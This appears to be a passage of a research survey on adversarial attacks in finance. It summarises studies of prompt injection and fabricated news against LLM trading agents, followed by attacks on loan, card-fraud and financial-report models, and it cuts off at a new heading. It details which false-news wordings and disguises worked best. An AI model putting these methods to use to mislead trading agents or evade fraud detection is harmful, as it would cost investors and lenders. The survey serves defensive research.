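Prompt injection is text disguised as an instruction. For example, an attacker might publish a post telling any AI model that reads it to ignore its owner's rules and buy a certain share. Information injection is a false claim presented as evidence, such as a made-up report that a company's chief executive has been arrested. The owner of a trading agent wants it to act on news, so an agent that sells after reading the false report is doing what its owner asked.

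Some papers use these terms differently. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" to mean rewriting the owner's instructions to the agent, which requires access to the owner's system. Zeng and colleagues also count look-alike letters and invisible characters as prompt injection, although these can hide false claims as well as instructions.

The norm bound from the textbook evasion problem is a poor fit for text, because replacing "rose" with "fell" changes one word and reverses the meaning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, use two other limits. If n is a real news item and n′ is the attacker's version, then

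similarity(n′, n) ≥ τ₁ and detectability(n′) ≤ τ₂

One language model scores how close the two versions are in meaning, and another scores how likely a reader is to recognise n′ as false. The thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ serve the same purpose as ε. The similarity limit doesn't apply to an attacker who invents a story from scratch, because there is no original to compare it with.

### An attacker who can only post

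Wang and Saxena tested an attack on a trading agent by someone who has a public account but no money, no broker and no knowledge of the agent's model or instructions. Their simple agent makes each decision with one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. It is instructed to follow the recent price trend and hold one position at a time. It receives daily prices, indicators calculated from past prices, the news, and its own cash and holdings.

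For each of 15 US stocks, the researchers recorded the agent's decision on ordinary news, then added a false item and ran the agent again. They counted any change in the action or the number of shares as a successful attack, even if the change didn't suit the attacker. Because language models can give different answers to the same input, the researchers also reran the agent 150 times without a false item, and its decision never changed.

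The main experiment used 25 false items and 20 instruction-style texts, each tried ten times on every stock. Together with the follow-up experiments, it covered about 10,000 decisions. False items changed 62% of decisions, and instruction-style texts changed 14%. Among the false items, invented events changed the most decisions (79%), followed by fake panels of technical indicators (65%), conclusions credited to several sources (62%), one-sided selections of evidence (53%), and vague claims about market sentiment (51%).

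The gap remains when texts that could distort the comparison are left out. A quarter of the instruction-style texts tried to make the agent misuse tools, which it doesn't have. Excluding them raises the 14% to 16%. The one-sided selections were partly instructions, because they told the agent to consider only the evidence listed. Excluding those raises the 62% to 64%. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that they didn't measure the effect of adding a harmless block of text, but the low figure for instruction-style texts suggests that this effect is small. They also didn't optimise either kind of attack, so a more skilful prompt injection might do better.

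In a separate test with 22 invented events, the agent changed its action in the direction the attacker intended in 87% of successful attacks. In most of the other cases, the agent dropped a planned purchase after bad news.

### What made a false post work

Two false claims, both about 30 words long, changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in all ten runs. One was that a chief executive had been arrested, and the other was that a finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. With only 15 stocks, the true success rate on similar stocks could be as low as 78%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. The claims worked equally well with and without the company's name. On three stocks, they still worked every time when Wang and Saxena added as many as 240 other headlines, but these were general market commentary and none contradicted the false claim.

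When Wang and Saxena removed either the source or the signs of urgency from the arrest report, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Hedging, such as calling the report unconfirmed, reduced success by 60% to 80%. They tested only one stock per claim and ran each wording five times, so the exact figures could differ elsewhere. Some of the edits also removed evidence, such as mentions of federal investigators or a trading halt, and a careful human reader would also give the report less weight without it. However, Lu and Zhang, whom Wang and Saxena cite, found that the claimed publisher made no difference to language models that forecast events from news.

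Success also depended on what the agent had planned to do. When it owned no shares, a fake panel of indicators changed 91% of its decisions to hold but only 12% of its decisions to buy. Part of this gap probably comes from how Wang and Saxena count success. They describe the panels as bullish, meaning they pointed to a price rise, so an agent that already planned to buy would treat one as confirmation and not change its decision. The two figures also come from different stocks, ten in one group and five in the other. Invented events changed 69% of planned holds and every planned purchase.

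In another test, the agent already owned shares, and none of the attacks changed its decision. But it had planned to sell those shares anyway, so the result doesn't show that it can resist attacks. On five stocks, attacks succeeded 70% of the time against an agent told to trade aggressively and 28% of the time against one told to trade only when highly confident. False news items written for one stock changed decisions about another only 7% of the time, so an attacker has to write new ones for each target.

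Counting any change as a success may overstate the harm from these attacks. The agent's instructions describe selling as a way to close a position, so an agent that owns no shares may have nothing to sell when it switches from "hold" to "sell". Wang and Saxena also simulated two months of trading in six stocks, with $10,000 of the investor's own money and $10,000 borrowed. A single false post made little difference to the final account value. The attacker could choose the direction of the trades but not whether they lost money. Repeated good news left the victim $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock rose, while repeated bad news cost $309.

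The simulation replays historical prices, so nobody in it denies the false report and no other trader reacts. Wang and Saxena justify their small, fast model by noting that news loses its trading value within seconds or minutes. But their agent decides only once a day, so it would have time to consult a slower model or a second source.

### Changing real news instead of inventing it

Rizvani and colleagues tested two changes to headlines that human readers wouldn't notice. One replaces letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the language model doesn't recognise the company and the system misses the headline. The other, an information injection, hides negative words in the web page's code, where the language model reads them but a browser doesn't display them. Both require control over the headline. A dishonest editor or someone who has broken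 into a publisher's systems might have that control, but an ordinary user of X does not.

The researchers simulated trading in ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025, including trading costs. Without an attack, the system returned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a version that ignored the news. They then repeated the simulation for each combination of company and day, altering all the headlines about that company on that day. FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, failed to identify the company in 99% of headlines where letters had been replaced with look-alikes. Adding hidden words reversed its sentiment score in 66% of headlines.

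The look-alike letters reduced the final return by an average of 3.67 percentage points, and the hidden words by 3.18. The largest reduction was 17.7 points, for Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. Rizvani and colleagues call this a loss of annual return, but they measured it over the whole 14 months. Altering Nvidia headlines with look-alike letters the next day raised the return by 4.58 points. A single day can matter this much because one different trade changes the cash available for later trades. A fault in the news feed that lost the same headlines should do about as much damage as the look-alike letters, so the results also suggest the trading system was fragile.

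The attacks had less effect on some models. OpenAI's o3, which works through intermediate steps before answering, still matched 88% of headlines containing look-alike letters to the right company, and these attacks changed the final return by only 0.5 percentage points on average. Without an attack, though, the system earned 16.8% with o3, compared with 19.5% with the most profitable model.

A defence that needs fewer resources is to clean the text before it reaches the model. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a program that converts the look-alike letters back, which stopped their own attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. An attacker could switch to other symbols or hide words in white text on a white background. The program also does nothing against a false claim in plain English.

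In *TradeTrap*, Yan and colleagues replaced public news and social-media posts about selected stocks with invented stories, without changing the prices. In a one-month simulation with about 100 US stocks, an agent that chose its own tools earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% with invented news. These returns are weak evidence about long-run losses because they cover only one month and ignore trading fees. The attacker was also stronger than someone who can only post, because the invented stories replaced the real ones instead of competing with them.

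A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% with the invented news. It never put more than about a fifth of its money into one stock, whereas the first agent put in as much as 77%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the fixed steps partly protected the second agent, but they give no result for it with real news, so the effect of the invented news on its return is unclear.

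*AutoRedTrader* is closer to the textbook attack because it starts from real news and searches for harmful changes. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) had already fooled stock predictors by adding one slightly altered tweet. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu and colleagues use a language model to alter figures, causes or the direction of a price move in Bitcoin news. After each round, their program uses more of the kinds of change that affected the trading agent's decisions. Over 60 days in 2023, altered items made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved, and the attack changed 16 of its 60 decisions (26.67%). When the agent also received a summary of past price movements, the attack changed 11 decisions.

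This attacker can also edit the agent's own instructions, for example to make it overconfident. Without those edits, the attack changed 14 of the 60 decisions. That is the closest figure to what someone could achieve by publishing alone, though the attacker still sees how the agent responds, which an outsider normally can't. The full attack reduced the agent's return only slightly, from 23.50% to 22.27%, and three rival attack methods increased it.

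The 27% in *AutoRedTrader* and the 62% in *Fake News, Real Crashes* do not show which attack is stronger. In *AutoRedTrader*, the attacker had to stay close to real news, and the targeted agent had a memory of earlier reports. The attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* could invent any event and targeted an agent with no such memory.

### Why a filter cannot tell from the text alone

Defences against prompt injection screen for text that resembles an instruction. A false report of an arrest contains no instruction, and a true report could use exactly the same words. If true and false reports are worded alike, a filter that uses only the text and blocks 80% of the false ones will also block 80% of the true ones.

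Removing the source and the urgent wording from every report would stop the attack on Wang and Saxena's agent, but it could make the agent miss real breaking news. They therefore argue that researchers should report both how many attacks a defence stops and how much genuine news it blocks.

The argument is weaker if false reports differ from true ones. The University of Colorado Boulder reports that fake financial articles tend to contain less verifiable information than genuine ones. A filter could use that difference, at least until forgers learned to add convincing detail. The filter would help less with a one-sentence post, since genuine breaking news is often just as short.

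### Larger models and teams of agents

Wang and Saxena tried five of their strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models. The table shows how often each attack changed a decision, across five stocks with three runs each. The last column counts invented events twice because two of the five attacks used them.

| Model | Invented events | Sentiment claims | Fake indicators | Several sources | All five attacks |
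|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o could check a fake panel against the real indicators in its input, but nothing there could help it verify an arrest report. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at resisting invented events, which Wang and Saxena regard as the most serious attack. It never acted on those reports for two of the five stocks, but they still changed between 33% and 100% of its decisions on the other three. Wang and Saxena conclude that GPT-5 is no safer, because its average is about the same as GPT-4o's, but that average obscures the improvement against invented events.

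The newest models Wang and Saxena tested were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. These tests covered three stocks and 12 invented events. When the false item appeared as an ordinary headline, it changed 72% of Gemini's decisions and 46% of Claude's. When the same item appeared in a separate block marked as adversarial, it changed 67% of Gemini's decisions and none of Claude's. A test that labels its attacks can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. The main experiment also used the label, so its 62% figure may be too low for unlabelled posts. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on the strongest models of late 2026.

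Wang and Saxena also compared the single agent with three arrangements in which several agents share the work, using eight stocks and one attack of each type. The attacks changed 75% of the single agent's decisions. In a debate, three analysts exchanged views over two rounds before a trader decided, and 74% of attacks succeeded. The analysts had all read the same false report, and their agreement made it look better supported. In a chain, a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, who reported to the trader, and the success rate fell to 28%. In the third arrangement, three analysts with different specialities reported to an aggregator, which compared their findings before advising the trader, and the rate fell to 9%.

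In both successful arrangements, the false claim still appeared in the agents' reports, but the trader received a more cautious summary and usually didn't act on the claim. The same caution might stop the trader from acting on a true report. Wang and Saxena found that the aggregator arrangement traded as often as the single agent on ordinary news, but each traded only one of the eight stocks. They didn't test whether the aggregator arrangement would respond to news of a real arrest.

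### Checking sources and limiting trades

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), an earlier review by Wang and Saxena, covers 15 academic trading systems. None of them both checked where a news item came from and compared it with coverage from other outlets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that studies of trading agents rarely record the inputs to each decision and their sources. Without such a record, an owner would struggle to trace a bad trade back to a false post.

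Wang and Saxena propose several checks but haven't tested them. An agent could act only on claims that the company has confirmed, for example in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. This would block most invented events, but also true reports that reach the press before the company confirms them. Alternatively, the agent could wait for a second source. That source has to be independent of the first, since an attacker can open several accounts and other websites may copy the first post.

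Checking the account behind a post is not enough. The 2013 tweet came from the Associated Press's real account, so it would have passed that check. Comparing the tweet with the agency's own news service or another outlet might have exposed it, but would have caused a delay while other traders were already selling.

A position limit can reduce the damage from a false report even when no one knows the report is false. In the simulation, one false post could lead Wang and Saxena's agent to trade about $16,000 of shares, or 80% of the $20,000 available. If the owner capped trades on unconfirmed news at 10%, the same post could trigger only $2,000 of trades. The cap would also apply to true reports, so the owner would give up some of the profit from acting on them early.

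## Which changes an attacker can make to transactions, applications and accounts

Other traders may respond to a false order, and a company may deny a false news report, but nobody outside the bank sees a false loan application. The applicant is limited instead by the format of the record, what they can change, and whoever checks the result.

The feasible set is the set of inputs an attacker could bring about in the real world. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, write it as F(x, y), where x is the original record and y is the correct answer. Leaving aside what a change costs, the attacker's problem becomes

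maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′ in F(x, y)

where x′ is the altered record. Research papers often merge three questions about x′:

- Is it valid? No real loan has a term of 36 months and 40 monthly payments still to come.
- Can this attacker bring it about? A ten-year-old account is valid, but a thief who opens one today can't have it by tomorrow.
- Would it look suspicious? Twelve payments of £99 at one shop within an hour are possible but odd.

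A record is in an attacker's feasible set if it is valid and the attacker can produce it. Whether the record looks suspicious matters only if a person or program checks for that.

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers usually also require that the original label still be correct for the altered input. Kireev and colleagues drop this requirement because a feasible change that gets the attacker what they want is a threat whether or not the correct label changes. This suits card fraud, where a thief's payment is fraudulent whatever the amount or shop. In lending, it would treat an applicant as an attacker for paying off a debt, even if doing so made them a better credit risk.

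### Why "imperceptible" has no clear meaning

A norm bound on changes to an image is meant to keep them imperceptible. Kireev and colleagues apply this idea to a payment record with two fields, the amount and the device. It is hard to say whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is perceptible. A thief also gains more by getting $2,000 past the detector instead of $200, even though that change is easy to perceive.

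The mathematical distance between an original transaction and an altered one can still be calculated, but it is arbitrary. Suppose a bank rescales amounts between $0 and $10,000 to lie between 0 and 1, and gives each type of phone its own input, which is 1 for the phone in use and 0 for the rest. Raising the payment from $200 to $2,000 changes one input by 0.18, while switching phones changes two inputs by 1 each. The max norm measures only the largest change to any input, so a bound of 0.2 allows the larger payment but forbids the switch, even though a thief with two phones can switch in a few seconds.

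*FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a paper on attacks against card-fraud detectors, argues that fraudsters don't need to hide their changes from people, because investigators see only the payments the model rates most likely to be fraud. A payment that fools the model never reaches them. Lending is different where staff read the applications. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) cites earlier work with a major bank, which found that manual checks could stop an attack the model had missed.

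### One loan application, field by field

An applicant asks for $12,000 over 36 months, and the lender's model predicts a default. The lender offers terms of 36 or 60 months. It sets the interest rate itself and takes existing debts from a credit bureau, so the applicant can't write either field. The age of the applicant's oldest account can only go up, one month at a time. The lender calculates the debt-to-income ratio (existing monthly debt payments divided by monthly income) and the monthly instalment:

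instalment = A × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A is the amount, R the monthly interest rate and T the number of months.

| Field | Original | Gradient attack | After projection | Found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $10,500 |
| Monthly rate | 1% | 0.9% | 1% | 1% |
| Term in months | 36 | 33.5 | 36 | 36 |
| Instalment | $398.57 | $350 | $398.57 | $348.75 |
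| Monthly income | $4,000 | $4,200 | $4,200 | $4,200 |
| Monthly debt payments | $800 | $740 | $800 | $800 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 20% | 15% | 19% | 19% |
| Oldest account, years | 6 | 7.5 | 6 | 6 |

A standard gradient attack changes each field independently, in whichever direction lowers the predicted risk. In this invented case, it produces an impossible record. The lender doesn't offer a 33.5-month loan. The stated amount, rate and term give an instalment of about $417, not $350, and $740 is 17.6% of $4,200, not 15%. The attack has also changed the rate, the debts and the account's age, which the applicant doesn't control.

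Projection replaces an impossible record with a nearby possible one. Here it rounds the term, restores the fixed fields and recalculates the derived ones. It leaves the higher income unchanged because the applicant fills in that field. These corrections remove most of the attack's gain, and the model may well reject the application again.

A search starts from the original, valid application and tries many variations that follow the rules. It might find that borrowing $1,500 less brings the instalment below $350. The gradient attack targeted that instalment but could not reach it by changing the loan amount.

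### Attacks on real loan records

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* on public records from Lending Club, a US lender. Their models used 47 inputs to predict whether a borrower would repay. They treated 19 fields under the lender's control as fixed, set 94 limits on the values of single fields, and specified ten relationships between fields, including the instalment formula. They attacked 4,000 applications that should have been refused, with a norm bound that kept each altered application within a distance of 0.2 from the original, where the largest possible distance is about 6.9.

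| Model and method | Fooled the model | Valid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, standard gradient attack | 22.20% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural network, gradient attack then solver | 0% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Neural network, gradient attack with penalties | 22.03% | 61.68% | 9.85% |
| Neural network, search | 99.90% | 100% | 97.48% |
| Random forest, search | 61.84% | 99.98% | 41.51% |

The standard attack fooled the network on more than a fifth of the applications, but none of the altered applications were valid. The solver, a program that looks for a valid record close to the attack's output, usually found none within the norm bound. The few it did find no longer fooled the network.

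Penalties work better because they guide the attack while it runs. For each rule, Simonetto and colleagues subtract from the attacker's objective a measure of how badly the record breaks that rule. For the instalment rule, the measure is the gap between the stated instalment and the one the formula gives.

Their genetic algorithm makes many copies of the original application, mixes fields between copies, changes some fields at random, and keeps the best copies for the next round. It compares copies by the model's score, their distance from the original and how far they break the rules. It needs no gradients, so it also works on a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

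*Constrained Adaptive Attack* shows that gradient attacks can work better than these figures suggest. Its improved attack recalculates dependent fields after every step, takes smaller steps when progress stalls, and starts once from the original record and once from a random one near it. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark for models that use tabular data, combines this attack with the genetic search. The next table shows the percentage of bad Lending Club loans that five neural networks still flagged under attack, with a looser norm bound of 0.5. Adversarial training means training the network on attacked records.

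| Network | No attack | Improved gradient attack | Gradient attack and search | Both, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The older gradient attack with penalties, run for only a few steps, did not lower any of the five figures. Someone who tested RLN with only this attack would have concluded that the rules of a loan application made the network safe.

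Adversarial training restored most of the performance of TabTransformer and RLN, but after it STG and TabNet flagged few or no bad loans, even without an attack. Networks with almost the same accuracy can therefore perform very differently under attack.

These success rates come from attacks with unusual advantages. The genetic search in *TabularBench* runs for 100 rounds with 100 new candidates in each, so it needs about 10,000 scores for one application. A real applicant gets one decision and would have to run the search on a surrogate model. The researchers also fixed only the fields that Lending Club controls, and a borrower may not be able to change all the others. The random forest, the only tree-based model attacked, was more robust than the neural network, so the neural network results may not apply to lenders that use other kinds of model.

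### Adding purchases to a client's history

Some models make predictions from a client's sequence of purchases instead of a single form. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, studied such models on four tasks with data from three large financial institutions. Two tasks were to predict the client's age group, and the others were to predict whether the client would leave and whether the client would default on a consumer loan. Each purchase record has an amount, a time and a merchant category, such as drugstore or cash machine.

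A client can't change past purchases but can make new ones, so the most realistic attacks only add purchases to the end of the transaction history. The researchers trained the target model on 65% of the data and a surrogate model on the other 35%. One attack adds random purchases, uses the surrogate's gradients to pick more damaging merchant categories, and tries the resulting sequence on the target.

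On the loan data, where histories averaged 268 purchases, six added purchases changed 56% of the target's predictions. They changed 86% when the attacker had full knowledge of the target, and 36% when the attacker used a surrogate of a different design. Fursov and colleagues describe their measure as accuracy after an attack, but their formula counts predictions that stay the same. Any change therefore counts as a success, including one from "will repay" to "will default", which no borrower wants. Nobody has an obvious motive to attack a model that predicts age.

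The amount spent made little difference. In a test on one of the age datasets, adding a single purchase changed 91% of predictions when the limit was 300 units of currency and 96% when it was 100,000. Both rates are much higher than those in the main surrogate test on the same data, so the attacker probably had an easier target here. The small gap between the two rates still suggests that the model relied mostly on the type of shop.

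The added purchases were feasible but unusual. On the same age dataset, only 11% of them belonged to a category the client had used before. A language model trained on ordinary purchase histories assigned the resulting sequences a lower probability than sequences with purchases picked entirely at random. A detector trained on examples of the attack told attacked histories from real ones with at least 99% accuracy on all four datasets, though it might do worse against an attack it wasn't trained on. Fursov and colleagues also built attacks that picked more likely purchases, but these were generally weaker when they could only add purchases to the end of a history. An attacker who has to fool the model and evade a detector has fewer sequences to choose from.

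### What the bank calculates from data the thief can't see

A bank's fraud detector receives more than the payment itself. In an invented but typical case, its input is

x = φ(t, h, s)

- t is the new payment.
- h is the card's history.
- s is the shop's history, including recent fraud there.
- φ is the bank's software, which turns all three into numbers such as averages and counts.

The thief chooses the payment amount. Working in feature space (the list of numbers the model receives), the thief might calculate that the payment should be 1.7 times the card's average, but has to know that average to turn the ratio into an amount.

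Suppose the card has four recent purchases averaging £120, so a £200 payment is 1.7 times the average. If the thief first tests the card with two £5 purchases, the average drops to about £82 and the £200 payment becomes 2.4 times the average. The number of payments in the last hour also rises by two. Both changes, which the thief doesn't see, may raise the fraud score.

Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that payments which produce the input values an attacker wants are extremely hard to find and may not exist. Attackers cannot see some inputs at all, such as the average number of frauds at a payment terminal over the past few days. The paper also summarises earlier work by Carminati and colleagues, which identified the time and the amount as the only features a fraudster could freely change.

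Attackers also get poor feedback. An approved payment doesn't prove that the model was fooled, because an investigator may review it later and block the card. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a fraudster with unlimited cards could avoid this problem by using each card once. Real fraudsters have a limited supply, and the paper leaves open how many cards they would need to pose a realistic threat.

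Real fraudsters seem to manage without solving this problem. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), a paper on a model of payment behaviour, describes a group of 374 account histories made up mostly of attempts to evade fraud controls. In this group, 95.6% of the follow-up attempts after a rejection went to the same merchant, typically within five minutes. In one case, the fraudster changed the card after the first rejection and both the card and the device after the second, but kept the same internet address. The third attempt went through two minutes after the first. Changing the card is easy, and it greatly changes the model's input features because it replaces the whole hidden history.

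The same paper describes account nurturing, in which fraudsters build up routine-looking activity before they misuse an account. These fraudsters know the account's history because they created it, so hidden averages hinder them far less than a thief with a stolen card, although neither can see the shop's fraud record.

### A company that writes its own accounts

Companies have more control over their records than cardholders do. A US listed company prepares its own annual report, the 10-K, and investors and regulators calculate ratios from it. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that wants to report higher earnings per share and also look less fraudulent.

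The fraud model is the M-score, a weighted sum of eight ratios. A score of −2.50 suggests that manipulation is unlikely, and a score above −1.78 suggests that it is likely. One ratio is profit minus cash from operations, divided by total assets, and its weight is 4.679. If a company with $100 million of assets invents $10 million of profit with no cash behind it, this ratio alone adds almost 0.47 to the score. Inventing profit therefore makes it harder for the company to avoid being flagged for manipulation.

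The accounts must also add up. A false increase in long-term debt, for example, must also raise total liabilities by the same amount. Raff and colleagues worked with accountants and a lawyer to list changes that real fraudsters have used. A company can record $1 million of maintenance as the purchase of new equipment, which removes an expense and adds an asset. It can invent a $1 million sale if it also invents a customer who owes $1 million. It can move costs between categories, which leaves profit unchanged but changes financial ratios. The researchers capped each change at between 5% and 40% of the original figure, although real frauds have included changes of more than 70%.

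They applied these changes to 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud. A gradient attack that targeted only earnings met both goals in 9% to 13% of cases, and one that targeted the average of the two goals did so in 2% to 4%. Their own method, which gives more weight at each step to whichever goal is doing worse, succeeded in 49% of cases with the 5% cap, 61% with 10%, 66% with 20% and 64% with 40%. The paper's abstract gives the success rate as about half.

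Success here means that earnings rose and the M-score fell by any amount. A company whose score drops from −1.0 to −1.1 counts as a success, although the M-score still marks it as a likely manipulator. The reports also did less well against a second fraud score that they weren't designed for. Between 27% and 37% of them met all three goals when the researchers added this score, compared with between 43% and 63% when the attack took it into account.

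A financial report can satisfy the accounting identities and still be false, because the identities only test whether its figures agree with one another. An auditor can also look for the equipment a company reports or write to its customers. Raff and colleagues note that their attack doesn't help a company evade an audit.

### How much protection the constraints give

If an attacker already faces a norm bound, extra rules can only remove options, so they can't make the best possible attack stronger, but they may not make it much weaker either. On the Lending Club network, the rules completely stopped the standard gradient attack but barely affected the genetic search. Simonetto and colleagues saw the same pattern in detecting traffic from hijacked computers, a task with 360 rules. Their search succeeded in 13% of cases after 100 rounds and in over 99% after 500, so an attack may fail only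 because the attacker stopped too early.

Rules can help protect a model if its owner designs them for that purpose. Simonetto and colleagues added inputs calculated from pairs of existing fields, each showing whether exactly one of the two was at or above its average. An attacker who changes one field may then have to change the calculated input too. The search's success rate fell from 97% to 80% on the neural network and from 42% to 20% on the random forest, even though the attacker knew about these inputs. Adding adversarial training lowered it further, to about 77% on the network and below 1% on the forest. *TabularBench* describes how a lender can also keep its calculated inputs secret and quarantine any record that breaks the rules.

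Applying realistic constraints can also make an attacker look stronger, because a feasible change need not be small. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) defines an attack as the smallest change that fools the model and satisfies every constraint. The Lending Club tests likewise limited the size of changes with a norm bound. Neither approach fully accounts for a thief who swaps one card for another, or an applicant who asks for half as much money, if the resulting record is far from the original.

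Some studies still test attacks only in feature space. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) let the attacker change every input the researchers had kept. At the largest norm bound, the attack fooled a gradient-boosting model, a type common in fraud detection, 65% of the time, compared with 26% for random noise of the same size. The data were network traffic, and the paper warns that some of the successful changes might be impossible in real traffic.

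What a thief can see and do probably limits card fraud more than the requirement that records be valid, but these limits are also the least measured. Lunghi and colleagues found few studies of attacks on fraud detectors, and none that combined hidden inputs, delayed feedback and a model that keeps changing.

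## Measuring attacks by cost and profit

A feasible set contains every input an attacker could produce, whether the change costs ten cents or $10,000, but the difference matters to an attacker trying to make money. A cost-bounded attack limits what the attacker spends, and a utility-bounded attack requires that the attacker make a profit.

### From costs to distances and back

The idea that attackers face costs is older than most research on fooling image classifiers. Dalvi and colleagues gave attackers costs in 2004, and Lowd and Meek did so in 2005. In this early work, as Kireev and colleagues describe it, the attacker looks for the cheapest change that gets past the model:

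minimise c(x, x′) over x′, where the model gets x′ wrong

Here c(x, x′) is what it costs the attacker to turn the original record x into the altered record x′.

After 2013, when researchers found that tiny changes could fool image classifiers, most of the field switched to norm bounds. That made some sense for images, where changing a pixel costs almost nothing and attackers keep changes small mainly so that people won't notice them.

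In 2023, Kireev and colleagues returned to measuring attacks by cost, for tabular data such as payment records and loan forms. In *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (2026), Tan, Zhao and colleagues apply the older minimum-cost form to payment fraud and point out that distance is only one possible choice for the cost c.

A cost function is more flexible than a distance. It can assign a cost to switching from one type of phone to another, and different costs to opposite changes, such as making an account older or newer. It can also add up the costs of several changes, so that altering five fields costs more than altering one.

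### A spending limit or a profit target

Kireev and colleagues define two problems. In the cost-bounded problem, the attacker has a fixed budget:

find x′ in F(x, y) that the model gets wrong, subject to c(x, x′) ≤ ε

F(x, y) is the feasible set, as before, but ε is now an amount of money. In the utility-bounded problem, the attacker will spend any amount that leaves enough profit:

find x′ in F(x, y) that the model gets wrong, subject to g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

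- g(x′) is the gain, meaning what the attacker receives if the attack succeeds.
- g(x′) − c(x, x′) is the attack utility.
- τ (tau) is the smallest profit the attacker will accept.

If the disguise doesn't change the gain, the profit condition becomes c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ. The attacker still has a budget, but it increases with the gain g(x).

Suppose a disguise costs $250. A thief who uses it loses $50 on a $200 payment but makes $1,750 on a $2,000 payment. If the bank trains its model to resist disguises costing up to $100, the $2,000 payment remains exposed. Raising the limit to $300 protects both payments from this disguise, although no profit-seeking thief would buy it for the smaller one. The larger payment is still exposed to a disguise costing $400. Resisting more disguises usually makes a model less accurate, so using one limit for all payments can reduce accuracy on small payments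 and still leave large ones unprotected. With τ = 0, the utility-bounded problem instead sets the limit at $200 for the smaller payment and $2,000 for the larger.

Both problems assume that the attacker can check whether a disguise works before using it. A thief often has to pay first. If the attack succeeds with probability s, then

expected profit = s × g − c

With a cost of $60 and a gain of $200, the thief breaks even at a success probability of s = 0.3. With a gain of $2,000, the break-even probability is only 0.03. A defence can be useful without stopping every attack. Cutting the success rate on $200 payments from 50% to 25% turns the thief's average profit of $40 into a loss of $10. If each failure also costs the thief a $20 card, the break-even probability for a $200 payment rises from 0.3 to about 0.36.

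### Searching for a cheap disguise

To find these attacks, Kireev and colleagues use a greedy search, which takes the best-looking step each time without planning ahead. It starts from the original record, tries every allowed change to a single field, and keeps the change with the highest value of

(score after the change − score before it) / cost of the change

The score is the probability the model gives to the outcome the attacker wants. The search repeats from the new record until the model's decision changes or the money runs out.

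In an invented example, a bank approves payments that its model rates as more than 50% likely to be legitimate, and a stolen-card payment starts at 30%. A new email address costs $0.20 and raises the score to 42%, a gain of 60 points per dollar. A different device costs $0.10 and raises it to 35%, or 50 points per dollar. A different card costs $20 and raises it to 60%, or 1.5 points per dollar. The greedy search therefore starts with the email address. If adding the new device then brings the score to only 47%, the attacker has to buy the card as well. The total is $20.30, which is 30 cents more than the card alone, and the card alone would have been enough.

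Such waste was usually small in the experiments. On card payments, the median attack cost no more than the cheapest possible one and the average cost 1.8 times as much, though a few cost over 100 times as much. TabNet was the only one of the three models on which the researchers could run both the search and a gradient attack, and there the search succeeded more often and at lower cost.

### How much the attacks earned

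Kireev and colleagues tested the search on about 600,000 card transactions from the public IEEE-CIS dataset. The attacker could change the card type, email domain and device type. The attacker's gain was the amount of the payment. The models were logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability), gradient-boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data.

The average profit from a successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. TabNet was the most profitable target, and the search fooled it on nearly every payment it had originally classified correctly. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model's accuracy was only 62% even without an attack.

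Changing all three fields costs $20.30, so the profit on a large payment depends mostly on the size of the payment. With a $10 budget, the attacker can't afford a $20 card and can change only the email domain and device, which costs at most 30 cents. The search still succeeded 45% of the time on average across the models, compared with 57% with a $30 budget.

The second dataset contains about 300,000 loan applications to Home Credit. The attacker could change 28 of the 33 inputs, and average profits were between $400,000 and $600,000. These figures count the whole loan as gain. That may be accurate for a borrower who plans to disappear with the money, but someone who exaggerates their income and then repays the loan gains far less.

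The researchers also kept the size of each payment or loan fixed in the main experiments. In a further test, they let the attacker raise the amount of a card payment but assumed that each extra dollar stolen cost the attacker a dollar, so a larger payment brought no extra profit by itself. A real thief can enter a larger amount for free, but has to weigh the extra money against a greater risk that the payment will be declined.

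### Training against a budget

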